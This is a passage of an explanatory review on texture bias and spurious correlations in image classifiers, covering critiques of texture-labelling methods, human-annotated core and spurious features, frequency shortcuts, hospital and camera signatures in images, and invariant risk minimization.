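To study errors in ordinary photographs, Hoak and colleagues needed to know which texture each photograph contained. They reasoned that if a network responds to a photograph much as it responds to pictures of a certain texture, the photograph probably contains that texture. They compared the network's probabilities for the 1,000 classes on each photograph with each texture's row of scores, and assigned the photograph the texture with the most similar row.

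They did this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which networks don't see in training. They called the texture assigned most often to a class its dominant texture. Networks were much more accurate on photographs with their class's dominant texture than on the others, by as much as 66 or 67 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). The networks' average confidence differed by up to 40 points in a similar comparison. Hoak and colleagues conclude that networks answer correctly largely because the right texture is present.

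Hoak and colleagues then turned to ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet networks confidently misclassify. Researchers call these *natural adversarial examples*, by analogy with pictures subtly altered to mislead a network. In over 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs, the assigned texture was not the dominant texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it was the dominant texture of the class the network named. They conclude that texture bias explains why such examples exist.

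The trouble is that the method takes its texture labels from the same outputs as the mistakes. Suppose a network with only the three classes of the invented example is given a photograph of a plain white apron hanging in a kitchen. Because of the kitchen, it assigns "waffle iron" a probability of 90% and the other two classes 5% each. The waffled row consists almost entirely of its score for "waffle iron", so its similarity to this output is about 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. The paisley and wrinkled rows score below 0.1. The method therefore labels the photograph "waffled", although there is no grid in it. Since the dominant texture of the apron class is paisley, the method counts the error as misaligned texture.

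If the network had recognised the same apron with 90% probability, the closest row would have been paisley, with a similarity of 0.95. The method would have labelled a plain white apron as paisley and put the photograph in the group with the dominant texture, and the network would have classified it correctly. Much of the accuracy gap between the two groups could arise this way even if texture had no effect on the network's answers.

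The same problem affects two smaller findings. Many classes had only one assigned texture across all their photographs, which Hoak and colleagues take as a sign that texture is a reliable signal. But if a network recognises nearly every photograph of a class, its outputs will be similar and tend to match the same row. Larger networks also had fewer textures per class, averaging 4.13 for ResNet-18 and 2.84 for ResNet-152. The researchers wonder whether larger networks are less biased towards texture or more, but the drop may only reflect that larger networks make fewer mistakes.

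For ImageNet-A, the circularity is worse because the ResNet-50's accuracy there was 0.00%, and a wrong answer tends to come with the wrong class's texture. If all 56 textures were equally common, two classes chosen at random would have different dominant textures 98% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some textures are more common than others and networks tend to confuse similar classes. But unless that figure is known, a mismatch in over 90% of the photographs isn't evidence that texture caused the errors.

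The network's top answer doesn't completely determine the labels, because the method uses all 1,000 probabilities and several classes can share a texture. Hoak and colleagues also have less circular evidence. They show photographs of unrelated objects that the ResNet-50 mistook for honeycombs, and the photographs look alike. On average, the networks' outputs also resembled the texture rows more closely for ImageNet-A than for ordinary photographs, which suggests that mistakes tend to fall on classes with strong texture associations. This makes it plausible that texture contributes to some errors, but it doesn't show how many.

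### How well people agreed with the labels

Hoak and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement. Ten computer science graduate students each labelled 200 validation photographs, choosing each time between the method's texture name and three others picked at random. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

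This shows that the labels contain some information about the photographs, but not necessarily about visible texture. The students had instructions to choose the most probable texture "given the other information in the image" if none seemed to be present. A student who saw a distant dog with no visible fur could reasonably choose "hairy" because dogs are hairy. The method would also tend to output "hairy" if the network recognised the dog. The two labels would then match because the student and the network had both recognised the animal.

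The students also judged only ordinary validation photographs, not photographs from ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 classifies most validation photographs correctly, so the students' agreement can't show whether the labels are accurate when the network is wrong. The claim about natural adversarial examples requires the labels to be accurate in those cases.

The students may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. They called several photographs of coiled snakes "swirly", while the method chose "flecked", which fits the scales better. Hoak and colleagues attribute the students' choice to people's tendency to look at shape. They also note that the students may have judged the main object while the method picked up the background.

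Independent labels would avoid these problems. Researchers could cut patches from each photograph, too small for anyone to recognise the object, and ask people to name the texture without seeing the network's answer. They could then compare misclassified photographs with correctly classified ones from the same class. Suppose a mesh pattern, such as a wire fence, is visible in 60% of the bird photographs that a network labels as honeycombs. The mesh probably contributes to the errors if only 5% of the correctly classified bird photographs contain one, but probably doesn't if 60% of them do.

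A program could do the labelling instead, but the choice of program matters. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared a convolutional network and three vision transformers, a newer design, with people's performance in recognising textures. The transformers' internal representations predicted human performance better than the convolutional network's did. Hoak and colleagues mostly used convolutional networks, so their labels may differ from what people see even when the network classifies the object correctly.

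The most direct way to test whether texture explains natural adversarial examples is to change the texture in a photograph and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Hoak and colleagues recommend this reasoning, but they compared different photographs instead of altering the same one. Burgert and colleagues altered photographs by smoothing them, but not the ones in ImageNet-A. No published reply seems to have checked the texture labels against independent ones, so the claim remains unproven.

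### Features on the object and features beside it

Researchers can also study what networks have learned by asking people about the features a network uses, without first sorting those features into textures. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units of such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. The network's next-to-last layer has 2,048 units, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of their activity. For each class, Singla and Feizi selected the five units that contributed most to the score on average.

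They then had five paid online workers judge each unit. The workers saw a description of the class, the five pictures that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the regions it responded to, and versions of the pictures that exaggerated whatever it detected. They decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose the main object, the researchers called the feature *core* for that class. Otherwise, they called it *spurious*.

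The first study covered 232 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000, with five features for each class. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, the workers judged 4,370 core (87%) and 630 spurious (13%). At least one feature was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15. The same feature can be core for some classes and spurious for others; one that seems to detect mountains was core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski".

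These annotations show that a classifier can make errors for reasons unrelated to the object's own surface. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks). When Singla and Feizi added noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points. Noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Ripples on water are a texture, so the network may well be using the texture of the pond rather than that of the duck.

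The annotations are much less helpful for a texture on the object itself, since workers would probably count an apron's paisley print as part of the main object. A heatmap also shows only where a unit responds, so it might highlight the same area whether the unit detected the print, the colour or the folds of the cloth. The exaggerated pictures may not show which it was.

As an example of how workers applied the rule, the Salient ImageNet website gives five workers' reasons for labeling the most important feature of the pretzel class as core. Two wrote that the focus was on the pretzel's structure, two that it was on the pretzel, and one that it was on the top of the pretzel. None of them considered whether a pretzel could lack the feature, but the question didn't ask them to.

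The instructions do include one case that resembles a print. They say graffiti "is not a part of freight car", even though it is on the car's surface. A careful worker might treat paisley the same way. But people add graffiti to a finished car, while a manufacturer makes the apron from paisley cloth, so other workers could reasonably decide the opposite.

Singla and Feizi first tried a rule much closer to the test for a class-defining texture, under which a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers called a dog's limbs spurious, because people can still recognise a dog without them. Singla and Feizi wanted limbs to count as core, so they dropped the rule.

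The workers had applied the original rule correctly. Limbs have a low PN when the rest of the dog is visible, for the same reason that fur does in a photograph of a whole cat. The replacement rule fixed the problem with limbs but no longer excluded paisley. The paper's general definition, that core features are "always a part of the object definition", would handle both cases, since dogs normally have limbs and many aprons have no paisley. But the main question the workers answered was where the feature was, not whether every class member has it.

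So the 4,370 core features may include many incidental textures, and the annotations don't show how many. The 630 spurious features are mostly cues from outside the object, and the list of those cues is incomplete because it covers only the five strongest units per class in a single network.

Newer work still uses location to judge relevance. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) divided each photograph into 196 patches and removed one at a time to see how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared the patches inside the rectangle ImageNet's annotators drew around the object with those outside it. If the outside patches mattered more, they took this as a sign of a spurious correlation.

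For correctly classified photographs, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest scores for outside influence in all three networks tested. Singla and Feizi had also found all five features of "space bar" to be spurious. Both results indicate that networks recognise this class by its surroundings, presumably the rest of the keyboard.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on features outside the rectangle is only a proxy for reliance on spurious features. For example, the rectangle can miss part of the object, or the object can be so small that the network has to use the context. They also tried exact outlines instead of rectangles, and most scores changed by less than 0.05. Neither rectangles nor outlines can detect reliance on an incidental texture on the object itself, such as paisley.

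## Classes that are defined by texture

ImageNet is a poor place to test the critics' second premise, that an object's texture does not define its class, because most ImageNet classes are objects with a characteristic outline. In several other fields, the images show no separate object, or the outline is unrelated to the label.

Fabrics are a simple example. Corduroy is cloth with raised parallel ridges. It is still corduroy whether it is made into trousers or a jacket, but people would call it something else if it lost its ridges. When the labels are fabrics, the ridges therefore have a high PN and the cut of the garment has a PN of 0.

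To diagnose bowel cancer, a pathologist looks at a thin slice of tissue under a microscope, after a laboratory has stained the cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The outline of the slice shows only where someone cut it, so the pathologist looks at the pattern inside. In a healthy bowel lining, the glands are similar in size and evenly spaced. In a tumour they are crowded, irregular or merged, and in the most disordered tumours the cells barely form glands.

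Much of the difference between healthy and cancerous tissue lies in how the glands repeat, which is visible in any patch large enough to hold several of them. Shape matters too, since the glands could themselves be called shapes and pathologists also examine the shape of single nuclei. Similarly, an orchard and a meadow seen from above can have the same outline, but the orchard can be recognized by its repeating rows of trees.

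For classes like these the second premise is false. It is a separate question whether classifiers use the texture.

### What networks rely on in three fields

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests on 15 datasets: five of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each, then shuffled the pieces of the test pictures, smoothed their texture or removed their colour. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results:

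relative accuracy = (accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means that the network lost no accuracy, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing. If a network with ten classes falls from 90% to 50% accuracy, for example, its relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

On everyday photographs, shuffling hurt the networks' performance most, while smoothing texture and removing colour did little damage. On satellite images, smoothing texture did substantial damage in all five datasets, removing colour did notable damage, and shuffling mattered less than it did for photographs. Burgert and colleagues suggest that texture-like patterns define many of the satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas. That is plausible, since people would also label an image differently if it showed rooftops instead of furrows.

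Results for medical images varied by image type. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy for bowel tissue and blood cells but had little effect for retinas and skin lesions. Colour mattered most overall, except for chest X-rays, which are grey. The retina and skin results are hard to interpret because those networks had low accuracy even before smoothing, and may never have learned to use texture. Their accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 44% for retinas and 54% for skin, compared with over 98% for tissue and blood.

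The contrast between fields is partly due to training. The photograph networks in the main comparison were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the satellite networks on ImageNet too, suppressing texture or colour hurt performance up to 20% less. But photograph networks trained from scratch still relied most on local shape, so pretraining can't explain the whole contrast.

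Some ImageNet classes are exceptions that an average over all 1,000 classes hides. Disturbing local shape did unusually little harm to the recognition of corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall. Bath towel, stingray and American alligator became unusually hard to recognize when texture was smoothed.

### Networks that neglect the texture

If texture defines a class, a classifier can also go wrong by using too little of it. Şirin and colleagues looked for this fault by splitting pictures into coarse and fine variation. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. In a picture of N by N pixels, the pattern numbered (u, v) has this value at the pixel (x, y):

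cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N] × cos[π(2y + 1)v / 2N]

The transform gives each pattern a weight. When u and v are both 0, the pattern is constant, so its weight measures only the average brightness. Small values of u and v describe gradual changes, such as shading across the picture, and large values describe rapid alternation, such as the weave of a cloth.

Şirin and colleagues grouped the patterns with the same u + v into one component. To remove a component, they set its weights to zero in every colour channel and turned the result back into a picture. In one experiment, they removed components from both training and test pictures and trained a new network each time. In another, they took a trained network, removed one component at a time from the test pictures, and counted the loss of accuracy as that component's contribution.

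In pictures of tissue, fabric and ground surfaces, a few of the lowest components contributed most of the accuracy. The very lowest contributed 28% for ground surfaces and 24% for tissue. Yet ResNet-50s trained without the lowest components usually did better, so the finer variation must have been more useful for classification. The table gives the effect on ordinary test pictures.

| Pictures | Number of pictures | Classes | Accuracy after removing low frequencies |
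|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue (SPIDER) | 77,000 | 14 | Rose from 84% to 88% |
| Ground surfaces (GTOS) | 30,000 | 40 | Rose from 69% to 77% |
| Fabrics (TextileNet) | 350,000 | 27 | Rose |
| Real and AI-generated pictures (TinyGenImages) | 35,000 | 2 | Rose |
| Galaxies (Galaxy MNIST) | 10,000 | 4 | Fell by about 1 point |
| Land cover from satellites (EuroSAT) | 27,000 | 10 | Fell by about 1 point |
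| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 60,000 | 10 | Rose by 0.6 points |

The largest gain the paper reports is 10%. This means 10 percentage points, since the paper also describes an accuracy of 0.88 as 2% less than 0.90.

Şirin and colleagues call this a low-frequency shortcut. They use "shortcut" more broadly than Geirhos and colleagues did, applying it to a rule that already does worse than an available alternative on ordinary test data. They favour the explanation that networks learn simple cues first, and that once a few coarse components reduce the training error, little pressure remains to learn the many fine ones.

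For ground surfaces, the coarse cue may be simpler than "shading" suggests. With the standard training settings, removing only the lowest component raised accuracy from 69.3% to 76.6%, and removing three more raised it only to 77.3%. That lowest component is by definition the average level of each colour channel, so most of the gain came from hiding each picture's overall brightness and colour, which depend partly on the weather and the camera. For land cover, the same information seems legitimate, since water and forest differ in average colour, and removing it lowered accuracy slightly.

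Coarse and fine variation are also not the same as shape and texture. The sharp outline of a shape contains high frequencies, and the texture of a quilt with large squares contains low ones. Şirin and colleagues leave the question of which frequencies correspond to which textures to future work. Still, one of their tests supports the view that the networks made little use of fine texture. Blurring the test pictures, which removes fine detail, hardly affected networks trained on unaltered pictures of tissue, fabric and ground.

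Adding artificial fog to the pictures, by contrast, lowered the networks' accuracy by as much as 70 points. Training without the low components recovered up to 40 points. This is the paper's largest gain but also its least surprising, because fog mainly alters the low components, which these networks were trained without. Under blur, removing the low components sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because the networks then depended on the detail that the blur destroyed.

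The paper also tests a more natural shift, using photographs of rabbits, flowers and other objects against backgrounds missing from the training data, and the gain was up to 8 points. It does not test images of tissue, fabrics or ground surfaces from a new hospital, shop or camera, so it remains unclear how much the method would help with the changes that matter most in practice.

Removing low frequencies improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of four network designs and three datasets. The two exceptions were vision transformers trained on fabrics. The fabric photographs show people wearing the garments, so the body and the background supply strong coarse cues unrelated to the cloth. The effect also depends on the training settings. With one setting, removing three low-frequency components lowered a small transformer's accuracy on ground surfaces from 60% to 35%, but removing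 seven raised it to 62%.

### Does large-scale training solve the problem?

Şirin and colleagues tested five foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and then serve many tasks, by training only a final layer on top of each. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5 points on ordinary pictures and 4 under shifts, so it still had some of the fault. DINOv3, which is about ten times larger, did not improve, though its accuracy held steady at first. CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply.

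On tissue, Hibou-L, a model trained on microscope pictures, reached 90% and stayed there after the first few components were removed. CONCH, which was trained on both microscope pictures and text, reached 82% but dropped sharply after the same change. A much smaller ResNet-50, trained from scratch without low frequencies, reached 88%.

Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP and CONCH depend heavily on low frequencies, but the evidence is weaker than for the ResNet-50 because they retrained only the last layer of each model. The other layers had never been trained on images without low frequencies, so the models may have failed because these images differed from their training data. The two models also do not meet the paper's definition of a low-frequency shortcut, which requires accuracy to rise when low frequencies are removed.

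### Skin lesions

Skin lesions fall between fabrics and everyday objects in how much texture defines them, because doctors use outline, colour and texture together. One common checklist covers asymmetry, irregular borders, variation in colour and the fine structures visible through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. These structures include dots, streaks and a net-like pattern of pigment. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) count these structures as texture in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*.

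Lucieri and colleagues trained separate networks on pictures that kept only one kind of cue. For shape they used a silhouette of the lesion, for colour they scrambled the pixels, and for texture they shuffled patches of a sketch-like version. Colour alone worked best. Texture alone did better than shape alone on a large archive of lesions, but worse on a dataset of only 1,011. They suggest that a network may need many pictures to learn fine textures, so a small dataset could make texture seem less useful than it is.

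Lucieri and colleagues then tried a training method that is meant to make networks rely more on shape. It uses the Fourier transform, which also breaks a picture into waves. The phase of each wave is its position, and the amplitude is its strength. Edges depend mostly on phase and colour mostly on amplitude. The method replaces a picture's amplitudes with those of another picture but keeps its label, so the network has to rely on phase. They compared it with a reversed version, in which the label comes from the picture that supplied the amplitudes.

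| Pictures | Ordinary training | Label follows phase | Label follows amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles and melanomas, small dataset | 82.0% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Moles and melanomas, large dataset | 88.5% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Five diagnoses, small dataset | 69.1% | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Eight diagnoses, large dataset | 85.9% | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Everyday objects | 97.8% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Dog breeds | 92.5% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

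The push towards shape lowered accuracy on three of the four skin datasets according to the paper's figures, although its text reports a drop on all four. Accuracy also fell by about a point on everyday objects and dog breeds, so the harm isn't limited to skin. The reversed version produced a statistically significant gain on only one dataset, of less than a point.

All these scores come from ordinary test images, but people usually recommend training for shape because they expect it to help under changed conditions. The study therefore shows that such training can worsen performance on skin lesions, but not whether any benefit under changed conditions would outweigh that loss. Phase also carries some fine structure, so the method doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly.

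### Textures that come from the hospital

Even when texture defines the classes, some of the texture in an image can be incidental. Hospitals, for example, prepare tissue slides differently, stain them for different lengths of time and use different scanners. These differences change the texture of the image without changing the diagnosis.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection that many hospitals contributed to. Texture statistics based on how often pixels of particular brightness levels occur next to each other differed between hospitals, and programs that adjust the colours to a common standard barely reduced the differences.

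A network classified slides by the hospital they came from with an average score between 0.96 and 0.998 for each cancer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score stayed above 0.85 after any of the colour corrections, including conversion to grey.

To find out whether this information affected other predictions, the researchers trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They tested each network on slides from the same hospitals as its training slides and on slides from other hospitals. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict at the training hospitals, 51 had lower scores at the other hospitals, and 20 were no longer predictable.

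The patient's genetic ancestry is the clearest case. For breast cancer, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Hospitals serve different populations, so a network that recognises the hospital can predict ancestry from it. The University of Chicago was the only contributor whose breast-cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry, and networks trained on slides from all the hospitals were more likely to assign African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry. Staining a slide differently doesn't change the patient's ancestry, so the stain has a PN of 0 for that label.

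Performance fell much less for tumour grade and subtype, as expected, because pathologists assign those labels by looking at the tissue. The networks had evidently learned some patterns that define the classes as well as the incidental ones.

Howard and colleagues think staining is the main source of the hospital signature, so colour accounts for part of it. Some of the lower scores may also reflect real differences between patients or, for rare mutations, chance. However large each effect is, the texture statistics still pose a dilemma. Making them equal across hospitals might hide where a slide came from, but they are also closely associated with the tumour's biology, and Howard and colleagues advise against erasing them.

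A network trained to recognise cancer can still learn features that identify the hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from the same atlas. Features from the network trained on non-medical pictures predicted the hospital with 70% accuracy, while those from the network trained to classify cancers in the atlas did so with over 86% accuracy.

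Newer models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that most group slides more clearly by medical centre than by biological class. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested how this affects diagnoses. They used slides from two hospitals at a time and varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from none to the strongest possible. The test slides always had none. Accuracy generally fell as the link in training grew stronger, though two models also trained on text lost little accuracy on one breast-cancer task.

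They also tried a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals. It lowered average performance in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset, possibly because it also removed useful information.

A cleaner way to isolate the scanner's effect is to scan the same slide on two scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study that did this. Models ranked the slides about equally well whichever scanner was used, but their predicted probabilities shifted. A doctor who acts when the probability passes a fixed threshold could therefore treat the same tissue differently depending on the scanner.

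### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs carry similar traces. JPEG compression, for example, processes a picture in square blocks and leaves a faint regular pattern that people rarely notice. To test whether networks use such traces, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often a training picture received its class's setting instead of a random one.

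The stronger this link was, the better the trained ResNet-50 could identify the setting, and the more a change of setting disrupted its object recognition. Under strong links, the traces had become a shortcut in the strict sense, because the model's accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training pictures.

In the unaltered ImageNet, compression and class are only weakly linked (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the danger is usually smaller than in this experiment. The experiment still shows that fine detail isn't always the right cue. Blurring the training pictures made networks less sensitive to compression with little loss of performance on ImageNet, but in tissue images the same blur could remove the pattern a pathologist needs.

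Whether a camera trace is incidental also depends on the labels. Compression is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a dog, but faint traces of how a picture was made are legitimate evidence when the labels are "photograph" and "AI-generated". Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression were also better at detecting generated pictures.

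## Whether training data can show which cue defines the class

Training data may not show whether a texture defines a class or merely accompanies it, because the images and labels can have the same statistics in both cases. Pathologists can tell that a texture produced by staining is incidental because they know that staining doesn't cause cancer. A classifier lacks that knowledge unless someone supplies it.

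Suppose one dataset contains 100 waffles and 100 pancakes. A grid is visible on 95 of the waffles, and cream covers it on the other five. A grid is also visible on five of the pancakes, which cooled on a wire rack. Another dataset contains 100 aprons and 100 lab coats, and 95 of the aprons and five of the lab coats are paisley.

| Class | With the texture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Waffle (grid) | 95 | 5 |
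| Pancake (grid) | 5 | 95 |
| Apron (paisley) | 95 | 5 |
| Lab coat (paisley) | 5 | 95 |

The rule "grid means waffle, no grid means pancake" gets 190 of the 200 foods (95%) right, and the matching rule for paisley gets 95% of the garments right. Any other statistic calculated from these counts is also the same for both textures. For example, Tian and Pearl's frequency formula for the probability of necessity (PN) gives about 0.95 for both, although the true PN of paisley is 0.

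More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a million pictures in the same proportions would make the estimates more precise but leave them identical. The exceptions don't help either. Five aprons are plain, but five waffles also have no visible grid, so the counts can't show that an apron doesn't need paisley while a waffle does need its grid. People know that the grid is still there under the cream, but that knowledge isn't in the counts.

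Real pictures contain many cues besides one texture, and these increase the number of rules a classifier could learn. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

### Correlation without sensitivity, and the reverse

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes between a feature being correlated with the label and the label being sensitive to the feature, meaning that changing the feature would change the label. The paper responds to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. To test this proposal, Eisenstein invented a tiny language of reviews in which each sentence names a food, such as "pizza" or "sushi", followed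 by a linking phrase, such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective, such as "delicious" or "disappointing".

A number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the food goes with the verdict. The four kinds of review make up these shares of the total:

- praise for pizza: (1 + α) / 4
- criticism of sushi: (1 + α) / 4
- criticism of pizza: (1 − α) / 4
- praise for sushi: (1 − α) / 4

If α is 0.9, 95% of the pizza reviews and 5% of the sushi reviews are positive, the same proportions as for paisley. The food is correlated with the label, but the label isn't sensitive to it, because swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes whether a sentence is positive.

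A word can also help determine the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive reviews say that a dish "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say that it "was disappointing" and half that it "wasn't delicious". Each of these four words appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so none of them predicts the label on its own. But replacing any one of them with its opposite reverses the label.

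Two textures can also define a class together when neither correlates with the label on its own. Suppose the labels are "matching" and "mismatched", and each picture shows a cup on a saucer, with stripes or dots on each. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the striped cups match their saucers and half don't, so the cup's texture has no correlation with the label. Switching the cup's pattern still always changes the correct label, and the same is true of the saucer. A developer who kept only the textures that individually correlate with the label would discard both cues that define it.

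In the language Eisenstein analyzes, a word is uncorrelated with the label only if certain probabilities balance exactly. They will almost never do so in ordinary data, so nearly every feature will have some correlation with the label, and that correlation alone doesn't indicate a problem. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject.

*Mutual information*, a more sophisticated measure of association, has the same limitation. It measures how much knowing a cue reduces uncertainty about the label. It is about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1 for both the grid and the paisley, and 0 for the stripes on the cup.

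Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, found a similar problem in real data. They used film posters and plots labelled by genre, and recordings of actors labelled by emotion. They ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label, and compared the ranking with annotations that marked features as core or spurious. Several of the 20 highest-ranked groups were mostly spurious. In one set of recordings, for instance, surface appearance was more informative about the emotion label than small facial movements were. The spurious features alone also separated the classes almost as well as the core features alone.

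These features weren't textures, and someone had to decide beforehand which were core. The result therefore can't confirm that those decisions were right, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside invented tables.

### Comparing several sources of data

Eisenstein gives a reason to look beyond one dataset. How often words occur together varies from source to source, but their meanings are fairly stable. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Similarly, a shop with plain aprons is easier to imagine than a town where people call smooth, flat pancakes waffles.

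*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this idea into a training method. Developers usually pool and shuffle their pictures, which destroys the information about how a correlation varies between sources. The method instead keeps pictures from different *environments* apart. An environment is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital, camera or country. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and pasture is strong but varies, so a network should discard it.

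Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats a network as two parts. One part, Φ, turns the picture into features, and the other, w, turns the features into a label. The objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other w would give a lower Rₑ with the same Φ.

Rₑ is the average error in environment e, so a lower sum means higher accuracy. The condition requires the same w to be the best choice in every environment.

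Suppose Φ detects only paisley, and just 5% of the aprons and lab coats in a second shop are paisley. Aprons make up 95% of the paisley garments in the first shop but only half in the second. The best response to paisley therefore differs between the shops, so no single w is best in both, and a network that uses paisley violates the condition. If Φ instead detects a bib and waist ties, and these predict aprons equally well in both shops, one w can be best in both.

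The condition is hard to enforce directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They let Φ produce the final answer, multiplied by a number w that is fixed at 1, and used this objective:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope measures how the error in one environment would change if all the network's outputs became slightly stronger or weaker. If a network relies on paisley and is tuned to the average of the two shops, its outputs are too weak for the first shop and too strong for the second. Neither slope is zero, so the network incurs a penalty. The number λ sets how much stability matters compared with average accuracy.

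Arjovsky and colleagues use a numerical example to show why ordinary training needs such a correction. They generate a label by adding noise to its cause, then generate a consequence of the label by adding a smaller amount of noise. When the cause and the label's noise each have a variance of 10, a standard regression on both variables gives the cause a weight of only 0.09 and the consequence 0.91. When the variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. The regression gives the consequence more weight because the consequence follows the label more closely than the cause does. A regression on the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, and IRM looks for this stability.

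The researchers also tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on the digit alone could be expected to reach at most 75% accuracy. The colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 87% in training and 17% on the test. The network trained with IRM scored 71% and 67%, close to the 73% test score of a network given no colour information.

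### The pictures don't reveal their own sources

Recording which environment each picture came from takes effort, and several research groups have tried to infer the environments from the pooled pictures instead. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They constructed two datasets of coloured digits. In one, the digit's shape defines the label, and the link between colour and label varies between environments. In the other, the roles of shape and colour are reversed. After pooling, shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and colour matches it in 85%, in both datasets. Each combination of shape, colour and label is also as common in one dataset as in the other.

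The table gives accuracy on test pictures in which the incidental cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Shape defines the label | Colour defines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the environments known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, a different division into defining and incidental features could have produced the same data.

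EIIL does well on one dataset because it treats the cue an ordinary network relies on most as spurious. This is sensible when the cue is paisley, but the method would also discard a waffle's grid. Some methods for removing shortcuts therefore work only if the developer has already judged, perhaps without noticing, that the easiest cue is the wrong one.

### Defining textures that vary and incidental textures that don't

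Knowing the environments solves the problem in these experiments because the researchers made the defining cue stable and the incidental one unstable. In real images, the defining texture can be unstable. Suppose a café starts pouring syrup over its waffles, which hides the grid on 60% of them, and serves its pancakes as before.

| Source | Texture visible on the class | On the rival class | Accuracy of the texture rule | Share of textured items that belong to the class |
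|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waffles, original dataset | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Waffles, café | 40% | 5% | 67.5% | 89% |
| Aprons, original dataset | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Aprons, second shop | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The paisley rule does no better than guessing in the second shop, which shows that it is unreliable. But the grid also looks unstable in the café, mostly because of the items without a visible grid. Only 5% of these were waffles in the original dataset, compared with 39% in the café. If the grid were the only feature available, the strict condition in IRM would reject it too, although the grid separates waffles from pancakes by definition.

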